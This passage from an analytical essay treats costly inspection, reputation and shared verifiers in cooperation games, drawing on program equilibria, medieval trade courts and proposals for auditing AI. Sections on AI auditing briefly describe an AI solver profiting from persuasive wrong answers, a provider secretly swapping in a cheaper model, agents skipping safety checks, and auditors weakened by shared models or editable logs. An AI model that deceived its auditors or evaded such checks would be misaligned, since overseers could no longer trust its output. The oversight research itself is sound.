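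An agent can avoid such proofs by running its partner's program against a defector. EBot, one of the programs in the competition that Duclaux and colleagues ran under replicator dynamics, does this and defects on partners that cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore exploits CooperateBot, and it cooperates with its own copies. But in the version of the game behind their main results, DupocBot defects on EBot while EBot cooperates. EBot cooperates only after seeing DupocBot defect on DefectBot, so proving that EBot will cooperate requires proving that DupocBot's own search would fail against DefectBot. A program that checks whether others inspect can therefore be harder for others to inspect.

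EBot died out in all 1,000 runs, while CooperateBot survived in 962. One reason is TitForTatBot, which runs its partner against CooperateBot and copies what the partner does, so it defects on any program that exploits CooperateBot. Given the game's payoffs, EBot could enter the final mixtures only if more than 75% of the population were CooperateBots. The set contained no true PrudentBot, so strict inspectors might still do better elsewhere, but the result shows that a population may punish programs that exploit trusting cooperators rather than the trusting cooperators themselves. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Their TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot.

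### Checks that a program seldom runs

PrudentBot tests what its partner would do to a defector and infers from this that the partner inspects. A program can pass this test with little computation by comparing its partner's text with DefectBot's, defecting if they match, and otherwise cooperating. PrudentBot can prove that this program will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates. Yet the program would also cooperate fully with a defector whose text differs from DefectBot's by a single character. A strict inspector could guard against this by choosing its test defector at random or by studying how its partner reaches a decision, but both make the test require more computation.

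An agent can also make the opposite mistake and demand too much of its partner. Oesterheld's simulating program cooperates without looking a small share of the time, say 1%, even with DefectBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives PrudentBot a threshold for how reliably its partner must defect against DefectBot. If the threshold is 99%, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate. If it is 99.5%, PrudentBot defects, and the simulating program, which mostly copies the move it expects from its partner, defects 99% of the time.

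If agents defect on partners that inspect less often than some threshold, no agent has a reason to inspect more often than the threshold requires. This is useful if the threshold is well chosen, because randomly inspecting slightly more than 34.5% of partners is enough to deter defectors, and visible code could stop agents from skipping inspections. For example, every agent could inspect 40% of its partners and defect on any that it finds inspecting less often than that.

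- An agent that follows the rule earns 3 − 1 − 0.04 = 1.96.
- An agent that trusts everyone is refused at 40% of its meetings and earns 0.8.
- A defector is refused just as often and earns 1.8.

The population keeps almost all the gains of cooperation, and skipping inspection is the worst of the three choices. But agents that inspect as often as required and ignore whether others do can still spread. While everyone follows the rule, they do as well as agents that also run the second test, and better if running it lowers an agent's payoff at all.

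This all assumes that agents can see each other's real code. Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when they can't. They call a player's deviations undetectable if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but acts differently. If both players can do this, programs that don't randomize can sustain only outcomes that would be stable if no one could read code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Skipping an inspection is especially easy to hide. A company could publish a program that inspects but run it with the inspection switched off, and only a defector would discover the difference.

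Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their setup, and they would not apply their theorems directly to people, companies or governments.

### Refusing agents that would have cooperated

Excluding agents that don't inspect also hurts partners that would have cooperated. When a strict inspector meets a trusting cooperator, the two earn 2 between them instead of 4. In the population above, where half trust and half are strict inspectors, the average payoff is 1.45, compared with 1.95 if the inspectors were ordinary ones. The population recovers this loss only if the trusting cooperators learn to inspect or disappear.

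Reputation systems have a related problem, because others can mistake a justified refusal to help for a selfish one. This is easy to avoid when everyone shares one list of reputations, but Okada studies populations in which each person keeps their own. If you refuse to help someone you consider bad, an onlooker who considers them good will think worse of you. Cooperation then collapses under a rule that works well with a shared list. Others could likewise think worse of an inspector that turns away a partner for not inspecting, if they see only the refusal.

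Okada finds that cooperation can be stable if people judge more generously, so that helping someone of bad reputation never harms the helper's standing. Trusting cooperators then enter the population, but they don't take over, because discriminators occasionally refuse someone by mistake and so give up c slightly less often. The population ends up as a mixture with enough discriminators to keep defectors out, and nobody has to exclude the trusting cooperators.

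In this model, however, learning about others is free. In one of Okada's examples, b is 3, c is 1, and people fail to help 1% of the time and misjudge what they see equally often. In a mostly trusting population, discriminators then save only about 2% of c, or 0.02 per meeting. If keeping track of reputations cost more than that, discriminators would decline just as inspectors do.

Excluding agents that skip checks works best when something agents do anyway, such as paying into an account, produces evidence of who skipped. Milgrom and colleagues' medieval traders relied on such evidence, since a trader could appeal to the judge about a partner who cheated only if he had asked the judge about that partner beforehand.

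## Can checking be delegated to a shared verifier?

A verifier is a third party that checks agents on behalf of others, as the medieval judge did. Sharing a verifier avoids duplicated work. Suppose 1,000 agents have 100 meetings each, and each inspection reduces the inspector's payoff by 0.1. If the agents inspect every partner, they make 100,000 inspections and lose 10,000 in total. A verifier that inspects each agent once and shares the results loses 100, or 0.001 per agent per meeting. If it inspects each agent ten times because agents may change, the loss is still only 0.01 per agent per meeting.

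A verifier can also go on checking when there are no cheats to find. An inspector loses payoff whenever defectors are rare, but a verifier that charges for its work earns the same fee whatever it finds. It could even promise to keep testing an assistant that always turns out to be honest, which Alice could not promise Bobble. A firm that tests assistants for thousands of customers could publish such a rule and stake its business on keeping it.

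Delegating checks to a shared verifier works only if someone pays the verifier, agents consult it, and it has a reason to be honest. A low lookup cost isn't enough to make agents consult it. If looking up a verdict costs 0.001, the three-strategy model still applies with 0.001 in place of k, so agents still stop looking once defectors are rare enough, though more slowly.

### A judge who sells access to records

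Milgrom and colleagues designed their model to deal with all these problems. Two traders who deal honestly earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn 0. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns a, which is more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. With a = 1.5 and a loss of 0.5, this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 and all payoffs halved. Each trader meets a new partner in every period, and each period proceeds as follows.

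1. Each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who has asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating can appeal to the judge at a personal cost C, but only after having paid for a query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force payment. Paying costs the cheat f(J), which is at least J because moving assets over long distances uses up some of their value.
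6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently.

Traders with a clean record always query. They deal honestly if both sides have queried and both records are clean, and otherwise they cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. Victims appeal, and cheats pay the damages. The last ingredient is the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a trader values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. It is close to 1 when traders do business often. Milgrom and colleagues prove that no trader can gain by departing from this behaviour if and only if

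(1 − Q)d/(1 − d) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of a − 1 and f(C).

The left-hand side, (1 − Q)d/(1 − d), is the present value of the 1 − Q that a trader in good standing earns in every later period. A cheat who refuses to pay the damages loses all of this, because every later partner will see the unpaid judgment, so a cheat will pay if f(J) is smaller than this value. The damages must also be large enough to cancel a − 1, the extra profit from cheating. Finally, J must cover C, since otherwise victims wouldn't appeal and the judge would never hear about the cheat.

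Take a = 1.5, Q = 0.1 and C = J = 0.5, and suppose no value is lost in payment, so f(J) = J. The damages then exactly cancel the gain from cheating and cover the cost of the appeal. The condition becomes 0.9d/(1 − d) ≥ 0.5, which holds when d is at least about 0.36. Traders can therefore be honest even if they value the next deal at little more than a third of the present one. The system also works with a discount factor of 0.9 in one of the paper's much harsher examples, where cheating yields seven times the profit of an honest deal, a query costs a third of that profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way.

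### Why traders query when nobody cheats

If all traders behave this way, nobody cheats and the judge always gives the same answer. An inspector in the donation game would stop checking at this point, but a trader in the model keeps querying because his partner can see whether he has done so. If he hasn't, he can't appeal, so the partner cheats him without consequences and he earns 0 from the deal instead of 1 − Q. However rare cheats are, querying is therefore worthwhile as long as Q is less than 1, the profit from an honest deal before subtracting Q.

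Milgrom and colleagues describe this as bundling. The judge sells the right to appeal, which the trader wants, together with an up-to-date check on the partner, which the community needs. Like strict inspectors, traders exploit partners who don't check. They need no second test to identify these partners, because the judge tells both traders, at no extra charge, who has queried.

Every trader pays Q at every deal, so in the example each earns 0.9 per deal instead of 1. The cost of appeals and the resulting payments also affects whether the system works, but nobody bears it because nobody cheats. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that cheaper, less complete information might be enough where the temptation to cheat is small.

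It is also an equilibrium for everyone to cheat and no one to query the judge. A lone trader who queried would still meet partners who cheat, and they would refuse to pay damages because a clean record has no value among people who never trade honestly. The system therefore works only if enough traders start using the judge at about the same time.

### A judge who wants a bribe

The basic model assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues then let him earn a fee from each deal and extort honest traders. Before a deal, he can demand a bribe from a trader with a clean record, threatening to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment if the trader refuses.

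This extortion can fail even if victims can't warn others. Suppose traders expect that once someone pays a bribe, the judge will demand everything that trader could gain from each later deal. A trader who pays would gain nothing from future deals, so his best move would be to cheat his current partner and ignore the damages. If he refuses, he misses one deal but keeps all later ones. The judge then loses his fee and collects no bribe, so he has no reason to make the threat.

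Refusing is better for the trader if a − Q is at most (1 − Q)d/(1 − d). In the example, this requires d of at least 0.61, compared with 0.36 when the judge is honest. Traders must therefore care more about the future to keep a judge honest than to keep each other honest.

Milgrom and colleagues found another kind of corruption harder to prevent. A cheat with an unpaid judgment can bribe the judge to hide it, then cheat again and share the proceeds. The next partner, who trusted the record, bears the loss. The paper leaves this problem unsolved.

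### Who judged the merchants in Champagne?

Milgrom and colleagues offered the model to explain how merchants enforced agreements without a state. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reject this account of the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts, and by the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens. By the 1220s the wardens held court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could fine people, seize goods and imprison debtors. Town and church courts competed for the same cases, which gave judges a reason to be impartial. Merchants could appeal the wardens' decisions to higher state courts. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that "there were no private judges", though they think it very likely that merchants relied on reputation as well.

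After about 1260, the wardens could also pursue debtors who had left. They wrote to the authorities where the debtor was, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In one case they threatened the merchants of London because the mayor had declined to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres. Authorities often delayed, and London once did so for seven years.

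Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that the wardens used such bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, by which time the fairs had flourished for eighty years. They suggest that a debtor could escape the courts only by staying away for good, and that most merchants had more to gain from future trade at the fairs than from absconding. This is the left half of the model's condition, with a public court in place of the private judge, so the objection leaves the model's central incentive intact.

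Shared verification removes the best-known example of paid queries. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants at the Champagne fairs didn't have to query before each contract. The authorities controlled entry, so a merchant could presume that anyone he met there was in good standing. They had done the checking for everybody at the gate, and no merchant could skip it.

The fairs' later history shows how a conflict of interest can undermine a public verifier. The counts earned large revenues from the fairs, so they gained by treating merchants fairly. In 1285 Champagne came under the French king Philip IV, who wanted money and was soon at war with Flanders. In 1291 his government arrested Italian merchants and released them for large payments. In January 1297 royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods for the crown. Merchants couldn't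 refuse the way the model's traders do, because the king had soldiers and prisons. But they could stay away, and the Flemish missed the next five fairs. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298. Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy for the decline, including the war itself and later bans on exporting wool.

Public courts can also reduce the private effort spent avoiding cheats. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) models traders who can rely on courts, on word of mouth or on both. Courts and word of mouth tend to secure different kinds of deals, so having both can help. But courts weaken the community's sanctions, because a trader who can sue is more willing to deal with a known cheat, who then loses less business.

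### Four ways to pay a verifier

Different ways of funding a verifier let different agents benefit without paying.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can free ride |
|---|---|---|
| Free publication of results | Volunteers or donors | Everyone who uses the results |
| Paid lookup | Agents that look | Agents that trust without looking, and agents that get the result second-hand |
| Checking funded by members | Members, in advance | Non-members, if members still deal with them |
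| Public provision | Taxpayers | Agents beyond the reach of the tax |

When reputations are published for free, they are easy to consult, but nobody has a reason to pay for them. Sasaki and colleagues' shared list of reputations failed for this reason. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a system in which AI agents report on one another's performance, and it notes the same difficulty. Each report uses the reporting agent's computation, bandwidth and time, while the whole network benefits from the better information, so too few agents may report. The system randomly audits roughly 1% to 5% of recorded interactions and penalizes dishonesty, which can make false reports unprofitable, but agents that file no reports would need some other incentive.

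Charging for lookups raises money from the agents that use the results, but those agents also protect everyone else, as the minority of investors who bought records did in Duffy and colleagues' experiment. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) applies paid lookup to journalists who investigate AI developers and pass the cost on to their audience. Users can instead follow free commentators, who don't investigate and make random recommendations. These users get no information, but they still benefit if the investigations push developers towards safer products. The law merchant avoids this free-riding by requiring a lookup before anyone can appeal, which works only if users value the right to appeal.

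Membership can exclude free riders if members refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't paid, as in Sasaki and colleagues' prepayment scheme. But a member may prefer to make a profitable deal with an honest outsider. If members don't refuse, outsiders benefit from the members' deterrence without paying.

The main advantage of public provision is that a tax removes the choice of whether to pay. Milgrom and colleagues add that courts able to seize property or jail debtors could save every trader the fee Q at every deal, because traders would no longer need to know each other's histories. If the verifier itself punishes cheats, nobody has to consult it. The main concern then becomes whether the authority is honest, as the merchants in Champagne learned.

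### When the agent under inspection pays

A fifth arrangement charges the agent that wants to be trusted. This removes free riding on payment, because an honest seller gains customers by buying a certificate. But the verifier faces the same temptation as the bribed judge, since its income comes from the party with the most to hide.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It warns that audits may become rubber stamps when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The bias need not be deliberate. Organisations that assess AI today are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and they need the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model, so even those that take no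 money from the companies have a reason to soften criticism.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, such as insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, and an industry-wide levy. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. They don't recommend one model, since there is little evidence on how well any of them works. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contracts that keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between companies and auditors.

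They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body would need checking too, but this regress is less serious than the one among inspectors because there are far fewer verifiers than agents. When agents inspect one another, finding out who really inspects means examining every agent, whereas examining one verifier that serves 1,000 agents covers all the checking they rely on.

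Users still have to pay attention to the result when a regulator checks developers for them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes an earlier model by the same researchers, in which safe development and effective regulation were possible only if users made their trust in developers conditional on regulators being effective. If users trust developers however lax the regulator is, the regulator loses nothing by saving effort.

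### Audits promised in advance

An auditor that decides case by case whether to check behaves as Alice did. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that solves problems and another that audits the answers. The solver gains from a persuasive wrong answer but loses reward if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches and loses some for every audit and every false alarm.

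Suppose the auditor gains 1 from a catch, loses 0.1 per audit, and faces no penalty for false alarms. In equilibrium, the solver misbehaves 10% of the time, which is the loss per audit divided by the gain per catch. If the solver gains 0.5 from a bad answer and loses 1 when caught, the auditor checks half of the answers. If the loss rises to 10, the auditor checks only 5%, and the solver still misbehaves 10% of the time. Heavier penalties reduce auditing but not misbehavior, because the auditor checks less often by just enough to offset the added deterrence.

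Agarwal and colleagues add that the two systems do not, in general, settle into this equilibrium. They propose a third program that keeps changing the rewards while both systems train, to hold them near a state with good answers and few audits. In their main experiment, one AI agent wrote code and another checked it. With this method, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B produced up to 52% fewer hallucinations, or confident wrong answers. The method needs a designer who controls both parties' rewards. A company can fill that role during training, but a market of independent agents has no such designer.

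Penalties work better if the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that announces how often it will audit each kind of claim from, for example, applicants for welfare benefits or credit. In one of their examples, people entitled to a payment of 1 can falsely claim 2, and the penalty if an audit catches them is 4. If the agency audits a share p of the high claims, a false claim yields 2 − 4p on average, so honesty is better once p exceeds one quarter. With a penalty of 8, the threshold falls to one eighth. Das and colleagues prove that in their model a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the agency worse off. This holds because the agency keeps to the audit rates it announced.

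If a committed verifier in the donation game could only stop the deal, it would need to catch defectors in slightly more than a third of their meetings, at a cost of about 0.033 per agent per meeting. If it could also fine a defector 27, it would need to check only one meeting in 30, at a tenth of the cost. Fines of this size usually require deposits or a public authority.

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who buys text from an AI provider that may secretly use a cheaper model than promised. The customer can pay for a close evaluation of the text and make the provider's payment depend on the result. If the customer commits to random evaluations, it can always save more by evaluating more rarely and promising a larger payment when an evaluation goes well. Evaluation costs then shrink towards zero, and there is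 no best contract. Saig and colleagues show that either of two restrictions restores a sensible solution. The first is that the customer can't promise more after an evaluation than without one. The second is that the customer can't commit to evaluation rates, because such a promise may be hard to enforce. Under either restriction, random evaluation never harms the customer and sometimes helps.

A promise to check is easier to enforce against a shared verifier than against a single customer. One skipped check doesn't show that a customer has broken a promise to evaluate 10% of texts, but a verifier that makes thousands of checks leaves a record that outsiders can compare with its announced rate. Planted errors and proofs of checking, which blockchain designers already use, would make that record harder to fake.

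### Shared blind spots

Inspectors who share a verifier also share its mistakes. Suppose b = 3 and each inspector independently misses 20% of defectors. A defector then cheats one partner in five and earns 0.6 per meeting, far less than a cooperator. If everyone instead relies on one verifier that permanently misjudges 20% of defectors, those defectors cheat every partner and earn 3 per meeting, while cooperators earn about 2. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the defectors that the shared verifier misjudges will spread.

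Hiring several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It uses a formula from survey statistics, under which n auditors whose misses have a correlation of r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises the total above two. Auditors that run on the same underlying model as the system they audit are especially likely to miss the same faults, so one auditor built on a different model can be worth more than any number built on the same one.

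Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls and pays the auditor, how few components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if a neutral party appoints and pays the auditor, the audit gets a low grade if the auditor shares the audited agent's model or relies on logs that the agent could have edited. The paper illustrates the method with assumed values, not measurements of real audits. In that calculation, a company's own audit team, using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, found only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen.

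### Registries and public funding for AI agents

Developers have begun to build shared records for AI agents. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, defines separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work. Its contracts went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the registry for independent checks had not been deployed on any of the blockchains it studied, so agents there can rely only on identities and ratings. Clients can leave ratings with little effort, but someone has to fund the work of an independent check.

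Free ratings also attract people who want to manipulate them. *AgentValve* (2026) reports an analysis of three blockchains that looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. It flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as possible participants in coordinated campaigns. Ignoring these reviewers would leave 16% to 87% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain. A common source of money doesn't prove collusion, since one company might legitimately fund many accounts. But manipulation would take little effort, because a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100. *AgentValve* therefore proposes limits on how much honest agents entrust to others, designed so that fake identities can't raise them.

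*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how agents competing for work on price and speed can undercut rivals by skipping expensive safety checks, much as trusting cooperators outdo inspectors. The paper proposes compulsory checks for certain kinds of tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. It would let customers choose cheaper, less thorough verification for routine work, but it warns that safety could become a luxury good unless everyone is guaranteed a minimum. Compulsory checks deal with the free-rider problem directly, provided that someone can see whether agents have carried them out.

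Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most general case for public funding in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce while people's capacity to check it grows slowly, so firms have an incentive to use unverified AI output. The firms keep the gains, while others bear most of the risks. Markets also supply too little of what makes checking cheaper, such as test suites and records of rare failures, because much of the benefit goes to firms that didn't pay for them. Firms that collect such records tend to keep them secret as a competitive advantage, so other firms repeat the same mistakes.

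Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund shared datasets and registries of outcomes, require common formats for audits and incident reports in critical sectors, and pay independent researchers to look for faults in widely used systems. They also propose making firms liable for harm caused by the AI agents they deploy, and requiring insurance above a certain level of autonomy. Their paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't estimate how large the shortfall in checking is.

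Shared records would lower k, the cost of a check in the donation game, while liability would raise what an agent loses by skipping one. If k is 0.1 and an agent loses 1 by trusting a defector, inspecting is worthwhile only when more than 10% of partners defect. If the agent also had to pay 9 in damages to third parties, that threshold would fall to 1%, and if k then fell to 0.01, it would fall to 0.1%. Below the threshold, an agent would still gain by leaving the checks to others, so keeping defectors rarer than that would take compulsory checks or a verifier that checks regardless of what it expects to find.
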